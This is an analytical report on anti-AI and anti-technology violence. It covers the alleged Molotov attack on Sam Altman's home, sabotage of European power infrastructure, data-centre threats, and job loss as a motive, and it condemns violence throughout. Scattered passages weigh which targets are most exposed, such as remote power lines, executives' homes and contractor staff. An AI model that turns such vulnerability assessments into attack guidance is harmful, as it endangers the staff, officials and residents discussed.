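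Far more people condone violence than commit it. In December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. In an Emerson College poll about a week later, 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 29 said the killing was at least somewhat acceptable. If the poll is roughly right, millions of young voters held that view, and almost none of them have attacked an executive.

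### Where the anger comes from

Anti-technology extremists generally believe that technology threatens three kinds of security, according to Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*:

- material security, when machines take people's livelihoods or make a few owners very rich
- ontological security, when technology takes away people's sense of who they are and their control over their own lives
- existential security, when technology could destroy humanity, nature or civilisation

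They tend to see technology as a single system, a "mega-machine" whose parts all depend on one another. This helps explain targets as different as a power cable, a car factory and a nanotechnology laboratory, which they see as parts of the same enemy. Lubrano finds these views mainly among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists.

A newer theory, specific to AI, sorts grievances by where the harm arises. Some concern the economy, including lost jobs and towns that supply a data centre's water and electricity. Others concern governments and institutions, which may use AI for surveillance and war or fail to regulate it. The rest concern private life, for example when a teenager dies by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. Fear of extinction belongs in the second group, because the complaint is that nobody in power will prevent it.

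The new factor is the accountability gap, described in The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026). AI systems can spread a decision across so many people that no one seems to have made it. Suppose a woman loses her disability benefit because software scored her claim as suspicious. The caseworker followed the score, the agency bought the software from a contractor, and the contractor built it on a lab's model. Nobody at any of these organisations decided to refuse her. On this theory, she or somebody who loves her may instead turn on a visible target, such as a chief executive or a data centre.

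The theory also holds that AI spreads faster than courts, regulators and retraining schemes can adapt, so people with a real complaint may conclude that no lawful remedy exists. It adds that attackers may switch to easier targets when prominent ones get better protection (target substitution). A company that puts guards around its chief executive might shift the danger to its researchers, or to a councillor who approved a data centre.

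### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring San Francisco houses owned by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate, and nobody was hurt. By about 5 a.m. he was allegedly at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, hitting the glass doors with a chair and telling guards that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices and a jug of kerosene. These allegations come from *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement.

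He was also carrying a three-part document. In the first part he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and he listed names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The third was a letter, partly in religious language, addressed to Altman in case Altman survived.

Federal prosecutors have charged Moreno-Gama with attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). US law counts a Molotov cocktail as a firearm. California has brought eight more charges, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard at his home.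 He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May.

A judge then refused the suspect bail. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that prosecutors claimed he spent weeks preparing, got a gun and ammunition, and drove from Texas. His lawyers replied that he had no criminal record, had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had hurt nobody. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

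In June, police were trying to identify a young woman they thought might be a co-conspirator. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call alone is weak evidence of a plot.

*Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled the man's preliminary hearing for 19 August. His lawyer said after the July hearing that he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. He has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, meaning treatment instead of prosecution, but the defence had not yet asked for it.

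### Fear of extinction as a motive

Investigators say Moreno-Gama was motivated by fear that AI will wipe out humanity, and the complaint against him doesn't mention a lost job or a foreign government. The best-known attack on an AI lab therefore fits neither a labour nor a geopolitical explanation. Posts under his name on the blogging site Substack express the same fear of AI, though the FBI said in April that it still had work to do on them.

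His public defender instead blamed his actions on a mental health crisis, telling reporters that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the danger of AI, according to the Associated Press (2026). Both accounts could be partly right, because what a man fears during a psychotic episode may come from beliefs he held when he was well.

Someone who believes AI could cause extinction won't turn to firebombs unless they also believe that lawful efforts will fail, that killing a particular person would reduce the danger, and that this would justify murder. The claim that killing one person would help is especially weak, because if Altman died, OpenAI would replace him and its competitors would carry on. The attack would also discredit people who give the same warning peacefully.

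Moreno-Gama may have hoped to inspire others. Prosecutors say his document invited people to join him, and in it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate killing, "I must lead by example". Lubrano (2026), in *War Against Technology*, connects this with "propaganda of the deed", an old anarchist idea that a dramatic attack will set an example. The accountability-gap theory fits less well here, because it predicts that people who fear extinction will choose targets whose loss would delay AI, such as infrastructure or key technical staff, rather than a chief executive's garden gate.

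### How campaigners responded

Groups that campaign against AI development condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, which warns about the risks of advanced AI, said that "violence and intimidation of any kind have no place" in the debate. About two years before the attack, Moreno-Gama had joined the online forum of PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but one had been flagged as "ambiguous", according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

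PauseAI probably could not have done much with this information. One ambiguous message in 34 is probably typical of many people who argue online about the end of the world. Moreno-Gama gave a much clearer sign in a podcast interview months before the attack. Lubrano reports that he suggested "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors charged with killing Thompson.

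Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, blamed the people who warn about extinction, writing that "the doomers need to take a serious look" at what they had helped to incite. Others replied that AI executives have issued similar warnings. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* covers the dispute and quotes Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but wanted it to work actively against radicalisation because people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme acts.

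Covarrubias's position seems the most sensible of these. A warning can be true even if someone who reads it turns violent, and people who sincerely expect a catastrophe can hardly stay silent about it. But they can explain clearly, before any attack happens, why violence would be both wrong and useless.

### Shots in Indianapolis and anger over data centres

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor. Gibson said he found a note under the doormat that read "No data centers". Less than a week earlier, he had supported a plan to build a data center in his district. Some residents opposed the plan.

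By mid-April the police had not announced a suspect or a motive, and the FBI was helping them. The note is good evidence of what the attacker wanted people to think, weaker evidence of who the attacker was, and no evidence of whether he or she cared about AI. People oppose data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, and many would object just as strongly to a warehouse that used as much power.

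The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres in the year to April. In September, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reported more threats to local officials and the arrest of residents at public meetings. The number of arrests is a poor measure of violence, because residents might be arrested for refusing to stop talking as well as for making threats.

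The same caution applies to the Netherlands, where police arrested hundreds of people after a protest over a Microsoft data centre turned violent. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that police seized break-in tools and items they suspected had come from the construction site. A crowd that turns violent, even if a few people in it brought tools, is a different problem from a man who drives across the country with a list of home addresses.

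### Sabotage in Germany, France and Italy

European anarchists have mostly attacked property. Lubrano lists four recent cases in which an anarchist group or cell claimed responsibility:

| Date and place | Target and damage | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Meudon, France | Fire at the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre | Equinix's alleged part in surveillance, border control and the war in Gaza |
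| January 2026, Berlin | Burned power cables; about 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost electricity | Fossil fuels and the power that AI data centres consume |
| 6–7 April 2026, near Bourges, France | Incendiary devices at electrical sites that supply arms factories | Links between technology, research and war |
| 7 April 2026, Pisa, Italy | Incendiary devices at the construction site of a university technology centre | Links between technology, research and war |

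Lubrano's list, published in May, mentions no arrests for the four. The claims of responsibility are therefore the main public evidence of who did it, and a small group has an obvious reason to exaggerate its part. Police in Rome arrested a 26-year-old on 3 April for allegedly preparing terrorist acts, but that case involves no attack. He ran an Instagram account with more than 200,000 followers and allegedly used it to spread instructions for making weapons.

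The group that claimed the Berlin attack, the Vulkangruppe (Volcano Group), has been active since 2011 and has carried out at least 13 attacks. In 2024 it sabotaged the power supply to Tesla's factory at Grünheide, near Berlin, and stopped production for several days. Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. In another attack in 2025, anarchists set fire to pylons that supplied the Adlershof technology park in Berlin, and tens of thousands of households lost electricity for days.

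Attacks on property can still endanger people. The Berlin power cut in January also affected four hospitals, according to HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism*. Neighbours may suffer more than the intended target, because a data centre with its own generators can keep running while the flats around it lose power.

AI is only one of the reasons given in these claims, alongside war, surveillance and fossil fuels. The Vulkangruppe was sabotaging infrastructure a decade before chatbots were widely known, and would probably have attacked something in 2026 even if AI had never taken off. This favours Lubrano's account, in which AI is the latest symbol of a system that these groups already hated. AI may still have influenced their choice of targets, since an AI campus is now an obvious one for a French anarchist and none existed in 2011.

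### Do these cases show an accountability gap?

The accountability-gap theory has a plausible mechanism, but these attacks are weak evidence for it. An attack would support the theory only if the attacker had been harmed by an AI system, failed to find anyone responsible, and then chosen a visible substitute. Moreno-Gama allegedly feared something that hadn't happened yet, and he seems to have had no difficulty naming the people he held responsible, whose addresses he had. Gibson, a politician, had publicly supported a particular building on a particular site and was clearly accountable for that position.

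A defender of the theory could reply that no single person is responsible for the race to build powerful AI, so Moreno-Gama picked the most famous participant. That may be true, but then the gap isn't special to AI, because no single person is responsible for climate change or high rents either. The theory would have stronger support if investigators found an attacker who had spent months trying to appeal an automated decision.

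The claim that people turn to violence because institutions are too slow has mixed support. Opponents of data centres have had a lot of success by lawful means. The research firm Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025, and by the end of that year hundreds of local groups were active in 42 states. Yet The Soufan Center found some of the most threatening language in these same local disputes. If violence depended on whether lawful routes were actually closed, we would expect fewer threats where those routes were working. The theory could still hold if violence depends on whether people believe the routes are closed, but that belief is harder to measure and may have little to do with what a government does.

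The evidence for target substitution is weaker still. The Soufan Center thinks the shift to local officials has already begun, based on how often activists threaten them. But someone shot at Gibson's house before anyone attacked Altman's, so the shooting can't be a response to tighter security after the firebomb. Gibson also seems to have been the attacker's first choice, since a resident who hates a proposed data centre has more reason to be angry with the councillor than with a chief executive in California.

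Labs should probably plan for substitution, even though nobody has shown that it happened here. Moreno-Gama's alleged list included board members and investors as well as chief executives. Guards at one house do not protect the other people on such a list, and someone who has already decided to attack may go to the next address.

### Older attacks on technology

Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, acted alone, killing three people and injuring 23 with homemade bombs between 1978 and his arrest in 1996. He targeted computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives as representatives of an industrial system that he thought was destroying human freedom. In 1995 he got The Washington Post to print his manifesto by threatening more bombings, and it still attracts readers. The man arrested in Rome was allegedly inspired by him.

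In Mexico, a group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild began mailing bombs to nanotechnology researchers in 2011. Lubrano also attributes the killing of a scientist that year to the group. That attribution warrants some caution, because HSToday reports that the group has falsely claimed several murders in the United States. The group claimed 48 attacks in all, including a parcel bomb that reached the home of a Chilean mining executive in 2017, and has been less active in recent years.

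In 2020, rumours spread online that 5G was connected with COVID-19, and within a few months people had attacked about 90 phone masts in the United Kingdom. The rumours were false, so a technology can provoke a wave of attacks without hurting anyone. Most of the people who set fire to masts needed no organisation and little skill, because masts stand unguarded beside ordinary roads.

Attacks on a lab's staff would probably look more like Kaczynski's, with one determined person choosing individual targets and possibly continuing for years. Attacks on infrastructure could spread more like the mast fires. A large data centre has fences and guards, but its power lines run for miles through open country, and the Berlin attackers targeted cables.

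Sabotage has not always led to killing. Lubrano calls the anti-technology strategy "bent on escalation", but HSToday counts more than 189 arson and vandalism attacks by the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front over three decades, none of them fatal. The Mexican group, by contrast, sent bombs to people in its first year. A lab may learn more about whether a group will kill from its initial beliefs about killing than from the number of fires it has set.

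### So many grievances, so few attacks

Any theory that explains violence by grievance must also explain why so many people who share the grievance hurt nobody. Polls show that most Americans are pessimistic about AI's future effects, but only a handful have allegedly attacked people or property because of it.

The accountability-gap theory's answer is that grievance is necessary for this kind of violence but not sufficient. Something else has to turn a few of the aggrieved into attackers. That is a fair answer, but it concedes a lot. If a fraction g of the population has a grievance, and every attacker comes from that group, then

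P(attack | grievance) = P(attack) ÷ g

When half the population has the grievance, g is 0.5, so knowing that someone has it only doubles the estimated chance that they will attack. Suppose half of America's 260 million adults are aggrieved, and five adults attack somebody over AI in a year. Then one aggrieved adult in 26 million is an attacker, and a lab that investigated its critics on this basis would have to investigate 26 million people to find one attacker.

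Rarer warning signs are much more informative. Suppose one adult in a thousand has publicly recommended killing executives, and that all five attackers are among them. One in 52,000 people in this group would then be an attacker. That is 500 times the rate among people who share the grievance, but nearly everyone in the group would still be innocent.

Explaining anti-AI attacks by the attackers' complaints about AI also risks being circular, because those complaints are why people call the attacks "anti-AI". A more substantial claim is that people turn to violence when they think they have no lawful way left to object. Researchers could test this by comparing towns with similar data-centre disputes, some where the council gave opponents a real hearing and some where it ignored them. If the claim is right, threats and attacks should be more common in the towns where the council ignored opponents.

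Nobody can yet say with much confidence whether anti-technology violence is rising. Lubrano sees a quiet escalation over recent years, but he notes that no comprehensive database exists and that researchers have often put these attacks in other categories. Reclassifying them would raise the count for earlier years as well as recent ones, which might or might not make the recent increase look smaller.

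If the rate of attacks per aggrieved person stays the same, doubling the number of aggrieved people in the example above would mean about ten attacks a year. That would be serious for the victims, but it wouldn't be an uprising. But the rate might rise, because attackers copy one another. Moreno-Gama had allegedly talked about Mangione, and The Soufan Center found a limited but notable number of messages supporting Moreno-Gama, though far fewer than Mangione received. The mast fires show how quickly copying can spread when the target is easy to reach. A forecast based only on how many people dislike AI would leave out this effect.

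## Job loss as a motive

Nobody has publicly traced an attack on an AI lab to a lost job. The man accused of firebombing Sam Altman's house allegedly feared human extinction. But some forecasters expect job loss to become a motive. RANE, a risk-intelligence company, said in September 2025 that job losses would be the most predictable cause of anger at AI, and that a few people would turn violent over them.

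Workers differ widely in what they want and what they have access to. Unions and other organised workers want jobs, pay or rules, and they can pursue these through lawsuits, votes and strikes. A campaign to keep driverless taxis off the streets can cost an AI company a lot of money, but the campaign and any legal limits on AI that result from it are ordinary politics, not security threats.

Employees whose employers are automating their jobs still have access to their workplace and know the building well, but they are far more likely to work at a bank or a warehouse than at an AI lab. Displaced individuals, who have lost their work or never found any, may be angrier, but they have no workplace access and usually nobody to negotiate for them.

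The argument that job loss will endanger labs concerns displaced individuals and employees facing automation. It makes five claims, and it fails if any of them is false:

1. Many people lose work to AI, or believe they will.
2. They blame the labs, and not employers or governments.
3. They think they have no lawful remedy.
4. A few of them turn to violence.
5. Those few attack labs instead of something nearer.

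### Job losses so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analysed payroll records for millions of workers up to June 2026. It found no economy-wide displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

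Nobody has established how much of this is due to AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) reports that the gap remains after excluding technology firms or controlling for interest rates and remote work, but shrinks after controlling for education. Some of the divergence also began before many people used generative AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) reviewed an earlier version of the study and argued that blaming AI was a flawed diagnosis.

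The British evidence is similar, and the cause is just as uncertain. King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) describes an analysis by Bouke Klein Teeselink, which found that hiring had fallen since 2022 in the firms and occupations more exposed to AI, mainly for junior posts. It also cites a 2026 British government review that found signs that AI had contributed to the fall in vacancies, but concluded that it was too early to establish the cause. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other research that found less hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it has not yet put a large part of the workforce out of a job.

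The American gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. This affects the threat because someone a company never hired has no inside knowledge of it and no former manager to resent. An applicant who receives 200 rejections often can't tell whether AI had anything to do with them.

Employers sometimes name AI as the reason for layoffs. Michael Varga, a former counterintelligence agent, cites more than 27,000 such job cuts in the first quarter of 2026 in HSToday's *When AI Disruption Meets Radicalization*. US employers lay off more than a million people in an ordinary month, so these cuts are less than 1 percent of a typical quarter's layoffs, though some employers may not disclose that AI was a reason.

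### Fear of losing work

Many more people fear losing work to AI than have lost it. In June 2026, 53 percent of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out of work* (2026). In May, 68 percent expected widespread job losses within ten years, according to Verasight's *68% of Americans expect AI to cause widespread job losses* (2026).

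Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) found that 27 percent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI. Very little job loss could produce that figure. If everyone knows 100 working people, and 3 in every 1,000 workers have lost a job to AI, the chance of knowing at least one of them is 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26 percent.

People also expect AI to hurt others more than themselves. In a British survey by King's College London, 57 percent of the public thought AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates, but only 38 percent of workers worried about their own job. *It's You, Not Me* (Akana 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. Workers in construction and retail mostly disagreed that AI was affecting their own job or career, while those in information and professional services leaned slightly towards agreeing.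 Someone who expects strangers to lose their jobs may vote differently, but has less of a personal grievance than someone who has been dismissed.

Fear of job loss could still cause violence without mass unemployment. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) suggests that AI's perceived effect on employment may matter more than its actual effect. The fires at British phone masts, which followed a false rumour, support this. In the King's survey, 22 percent of the public and 34 percent of students thought AI would eliminate jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest. Respondents were not asked whether they would take part in it.

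### Whom people blame

The share of Americans who describe themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*.

People who have lost a job seem less inclined to blame AI for it. In Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* (2025), 73 percent of Americans who had lost a job in the past year said AI had nothing to do with it, and 13 percent said it did. The survey had only 139 respondents, so the 13 percent is about 18 people, and the answers might be different now. King's College London asked Britons what had contributed most to a fall of about a third in entry-level vacancies. Ten percent chose AI, 20 percent rising employment costs, and 31 percent a combination of causes. Among students, 19 percent chose AI.

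Blaming AI is also different from blaming the companies that develop it, and none of these polls asked people to choose between labs, employers and governments. The closest question, reported in Trade and Industry Development's *59% of Workers Expect Employers to Use AI to Cut Jobs*, was about who is most responsible for the ethical use of AI at work. Among workers, 39 percent chose employers, 24 percent chose technology companies and 19 percent chose government. Ethical use is a much broader subject than dismissals, so these answers are only weak evidence of whom workers would blame for job losses.

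Resentment over who profits from AI is also not directed specifically at AI labs. In NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), 51 percent of workers expected the benefits to go only or mostly to business owners and executives, a description that fits a worker's own boss as well as a lab's chief executive.

Varga expects many displaced people to blame the government, immigrants or political opponents, depending on what they already believe. Someone who loses a job to AI and blames immigrants may become a danger to immigrants, but probably not to a lab.

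People could blame labs more for job losses even if AI displaced no more workers than it does now. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, warned in May 2025 that AI might eliminate half of junior office jobs by 2030. He has since changed his view, but a person who can't find work may remember the original forecast. Employers also have a reason to cite AI when they dismiss people, because investing in new technology sounds better to shareholders than poor sales. If they do this more often, more of their former staff will hear that AI took their jobs.

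### Whether people see a lawful remedy

CBS News found that most Americans doubted government policy would ensure that AI is used appropriately. Gizmodo reports that in a March survey of about 6,600 people by the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026), nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses.

These answers show distrust, but people who distrust a government can still think it is worthwhile to vote, sue or protest. Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance to voters more than any other issue over the past year, although it still ranked only 29th out of 39. This rise gives politicians a reason to offer a plan, and people who expect one are less likely to think they have run out of lawful options.

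Job loss is also easier to remedy than fear of extinction. Russell Lundberg, a security researcher, argues in HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern* that anger over a lost job has a natural limit, because the person wants something concrete. A new job or a decent payment would satisfy many people, but wouldn't reassure someone who thinks AI will kill everyone.

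This reassurance depends on how fast AI improves. In a King's survey, half of the British public said that widespread AI job losses would be worse than a normal recession, because AI would keep taking jobs before workers could recover. If a dismissed bookkeeper retrains twice and AI takes over both new occupations, she may reasonably stop believing that retraining will help her.

### From grievance to violence

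Varga argues that relative deprivation, the gap between what people were led to expect and what they get, predicts political violence better than poverty does. That gap is wide for unemployed graduates with large student debts. Varga's company sells a threat-detection product, so he has a commercial interest in people taking this threat seriously, but relative deprivation is a long-established idea in research on radicalisation.

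Loss of status may matter as much as loss of income. A translator whose clients switch to AI loses income, and may also feel that her skill was never worth much. The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall found that people's sense of their social standing predicted support for the radical right better than their material position did. But voting for a radical party is lawful, so this finding doesn't show that lost status makes people violent.

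Relative deprivation can also shrink while conditions get worse, because people's expectations can fall too. In the King's survey, 60 percent of students already agreed that AI would make the job market much tougher by the time they graduated. Someone who expects a hard job search may be less bitter about it than someone who chose computer science in 2021 because people called it a safe career.

Approving of violence is different from committing it. In an Emerson College poll taken after the killing of the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson, 17 percent of all voters and 41 percent of those under 30 found the killing acceptable. These figures may be too high. The political scientist Sean Westwood and his colleagues showed in 2022 that vague questions and inattentive respondents had inflated earlier estimates of Americans' support for political violence. Thompson's killing was also unrelated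 to employment.

The approval may still influence a potential attacker. Someone who expects to become a folk hero has a reason to act even if the attack achieves nothing.

### What machine-breakers attacked

English textile workers known as Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign in 1811. William Lee had invented the frame in 1589, and the knitters of Nottinghamshire had long made their living from it. They objected to employers who used frames to make cheap, inferior goods, cut pay or hired untrained workers, and they often spared the frames of employers who kept to the customary terms. Luddites in Yorkshire and Lancashire, by contrast, opposed newer machines and attacked the mills that used them. In April 1812 a group of them shot and killed William Horsfall, a mill owner.

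The Swing Riots of 1830 were a revolt by farm labourers, mainly in southern and eastern England. The labourers demanded higher wages, burned haystacks and broke the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. Their main targets were the farmers who employed them. Andrew Meikle, the Scottish engineer who developed the threshing machine, had died in 1811.

The economic historians Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found more riots in parishes that had threshing machines. Those parishes might have been more troubled for other reasons, so the two also compared parishes by soil. Farmers adopted the machines more often where the soil was heavy, and parishes with heavy soil also had more riots, which suggests that the machines caused unrest. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work and stronger where the enclosure of common land had already made them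 poor.

Machine-breaking also materially delayed the spread of threshing machines in the affected counties, according to later research. Farmers whose machines were destroyed could go back to threshing by hand. Attackers would find it much harder to repeat this success against a lab, because the lab can restore its model from a copy elsewhere.

Machine-breakers sometimes attacked inventors. In 1768 a crowd broke into James Hargreaves's house in Lancashire and destroyed his spinning jennies, and in 1816 attackers smashed 55 lace machines at the Loughborough factory of their inventor, John Heathcoat. Both men owned the machines that were destroyed and lived or worked near the people those machines affected. Inventors who lived far away or had died long before were safe from this kind of attack.

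These cases support the claim that losing work can cause violence, but they suggest that attackers would target an employer rather than a lab. Two differences make the comparison less reassuring for labs. A labourer could find the threshing machine in the farmer's barn, but a dismissed call-centre worker could smash only office computers that also do many other things. And like Heathcoat but unlike Meikle, a lab usually still owns and runs the system that does the work.

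The attacker might therefore look for a more visible target. RANE expects companies that adopt AI to face attacks on their offices, and lists self-driving cars, delivery robots and exposed network equipment as likely targets because they are easier to reach than data centres. The Soufan Center found that calls to destroy data centres before the centres destroyed people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in online discussions of the subject. Many of these data centres don't belong to a lab, though a lab may rent computing power in them.

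### The warehouse fire in Ontario, California

On 7 April 2026 a fire destroyed a 1.2-million-square-foot warehouse in Ontario, California, that held paper goods for Kimberly-Clark. It caused about $500 million in damage but injured nobody. Prosecutors charged Chamel Abdulkarim, a 29-year-old employee of NFI Industries, the contractor that ran the warehouse, with setting the fire. According to the Justice Department's *Inland Empire Man Federally Charged with Deliberately Setting Fires*, he filmed himself lighting pallets of paper and complained that his pay was too low to live on.

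Abdulkarim allegedly texted, "All you had to do was pay us enough to live." He also allegedly compared his act to Thompson's killing and predicted that "a lot of people are going to understand". The federal arson charge carries five to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty to separate state charges on 13 April (FOX LA's *Chamel Abdulkarim*).

Some researchers treat the fire as a preview of attacks by workers whose jobs AI threatens. Warehouses are among the workplaces most exposed to automation, and the suspect was an employee who allegedly acted alone, out of a grievance against a company, at a site he could easily enter. ASIS International's *Ideology and Anger* (2026), written for security professionals, reports that investigators suspected class-based grievances and anti-corporate sentiment as motives.

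But Abdulkarim's alleged complaint was about wages, and he is not accused of mentioning AI. He would have had the same complaint in a warehouse without robots. Counting the fire as an AI attack because AI might someday replace warehouse workers would make almost any workplace crime an AI attack. If the allegations are true, he burned the building where he worked, which also counts against the idea that angry workers will go after labs.

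The fire is much better evidence of how much damage one employee can do. Even an attacker in the weakest of RAND's grades could afford to start one, since lighting a pallet of paper costs almost nothing. A well-built data centre is harder to burn than a warehouse full of paper, but it also depends on guards, cleaners and technicians, many of whom work for contractors.

A quarrel over a contractor's wages could therefore damage a lab that had no part in it. NFI owned neither the paper nor the building, and a technician with a similar grievance might destroy chips that his employer doesn't own. A lab could reduce this risk by checking how its contractors pay and treat their staff, as well as screening those staff for criminal records.

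### Does organisation prevent violence?

Lundberg argues that organisation usually prevents violence, at least at first. A union lets workers pursue a grievance through bargaining, lobbying or the courts, and its leaders have a stake in keeping the dispute legal. His example is New York's taxi and rideshare drivers, who feared losing their work to robotaxis. They attacked nothing and instead pressed the state through a union with 28,000 members until it withdrew a proposal to allow robotaxis, and the city let a testing permit lapse.

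White-collar workers and new graduates mostly have no such organisation. Lundberg thinks this keeps them quiet for now, and notes that some have only booed speakers who praise AI at graduation ceremonies. He worries about what would happen if someone later organised them around the claim that the system will never help.

The New York case shows that a union can win without violence, but it is weaker evidence of what members do when they lose. Some unions have used violence. In 1910 a bomb killed 21 people at the Los Angeles Times, which opposed unions. The bomber's brother was a senior official of an ironworkers' union that had been bombing employers' property for years.

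The English cases suggest that organisation does most to prevent violence when the law allows it to achieve something. Unions were illegal in 1811, though the Luddites were fairly well organised in secret. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, six years before the Swing Riots, but few farm labourers had joined one. Caprettini and Voth found less rioting where labourers had other work, which suggests that jobs can also prevent violence without a union.

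Lundberg's claim is plausible but rests on historical examples chosen to illustrate it. Researchers could test it by counting threats, damage and assaults at similar workplaces with and without unions after employers announce automation. They would have to account for the possibility that unions are more common where labor relations are already bad.

Whatever effect unions have, a lab has little security reason to oppose them. A negotiated limit on AI in one industry may reduce the lab's sales, but it also shows other workers that they can protect themselves lawfully.

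### How a backlash could change the threat

A rough calculation shows how the five claims combine. Its inputs are invented, except for the 13 percent of people who blame AI for losing their jobs, which comes from Verasight's small survey. Suppose two million Americans lose their jobs to AI in a year and 13 percent of them blame AI. That is 260,000 people, if blaming AI counts as blaming labs. If half of them see no lawful remedy, 130,000 remain. If one in 50,000 of those commits an attack, there are 2.6 attacks a year. If a quarter of the attackers choose a lab, there are about two attacks on labs every three years.

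In this calculation, quadrupling the share who blame AI has the same effect as quadrupling the number of lost jobs. Blame could change much faster than employment, for example if a famous company laid off thousands of people and credited a particular lab's model. Labs that watch only unemployment figures might therefore miss a sharp rise in the danger.

Lone attackers are the most direct risk to staff. RANE expects small anti-AI groups to favour attacks on property, partly to avoid killing anyone, while lone attackers are less inhibited about attacking people. A displaced worker acting alone would probably have little skill and no access to a lab's offices, so executives' homes and public events are more exposed than model weights.

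**Sabotage at work** needs less travel and planning. Most of it would happen at companies that buy AI, so it would harm the lab only indirectly. But labs also pay people to write and grade training examples, sometimes in occupations the model could replace. A resentful contractor could submit careless or misleading work, which would damage the model's integrity and look much like ordinary mistakes.

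Hostile states could exploit job loss in two ways. Varga thinks they could amplify people's anger about it and direct that anger at American targets, since much of the world sees AI as an American technology. They could also hire people who need money. In March 2024 a group of men burned a warehouse in east London that stored supplies for Ukraine. Their organiser had taken the job from the Russian mercenary company Wagner over Telegram, and he recruited others by offering to pay them. Unemployment could make such offers more tempting, even to people with no strong feelings about AI. A former lab employee with debts would be a more valuable recruit, for the same reasons that foreign intelligence services value current staff.

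**Less public help to police** is the most speculative risk. Police often depend on relatives, colleagues and strangers to report a threat or identify a suspect, and people who sympathise with an attacker may keep quiet. Two of the cases above show little sign of this so far. A McDonald's employee phoned the police about the man now charged with killing Thompson, even though many people were praising the killer online. In the warehouse case, someone Abdulkarim knew recorded a phone call with him that prosecutors now cite.

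People may be less willing to report a suspect when nobody has been hurt. A neighbour who would report a murder suspect might not report someone who cut a cable to an unpopular data centre, particularly if the neighbour's son had been looking for work for a year.

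## Religious belief as a motive

A new job wouldn't placate someone who believes that God forbids AI, which is a reason to take religious motives seriously. In November 2025 The Soufan Center listed religious concerns among the causes of resistance to AI but gave no example of a religious threat.

People use the word "religious" for four things that carry very different risks:

- criticism of AI that rests on a faith's moral teaching
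- apocalyptic readings, which give AI a part in a prophecy about the end of the world
- religious language in a complaint that doesn't depend on any faith
- violence that the attacker believes a faith commands

### Moral objections

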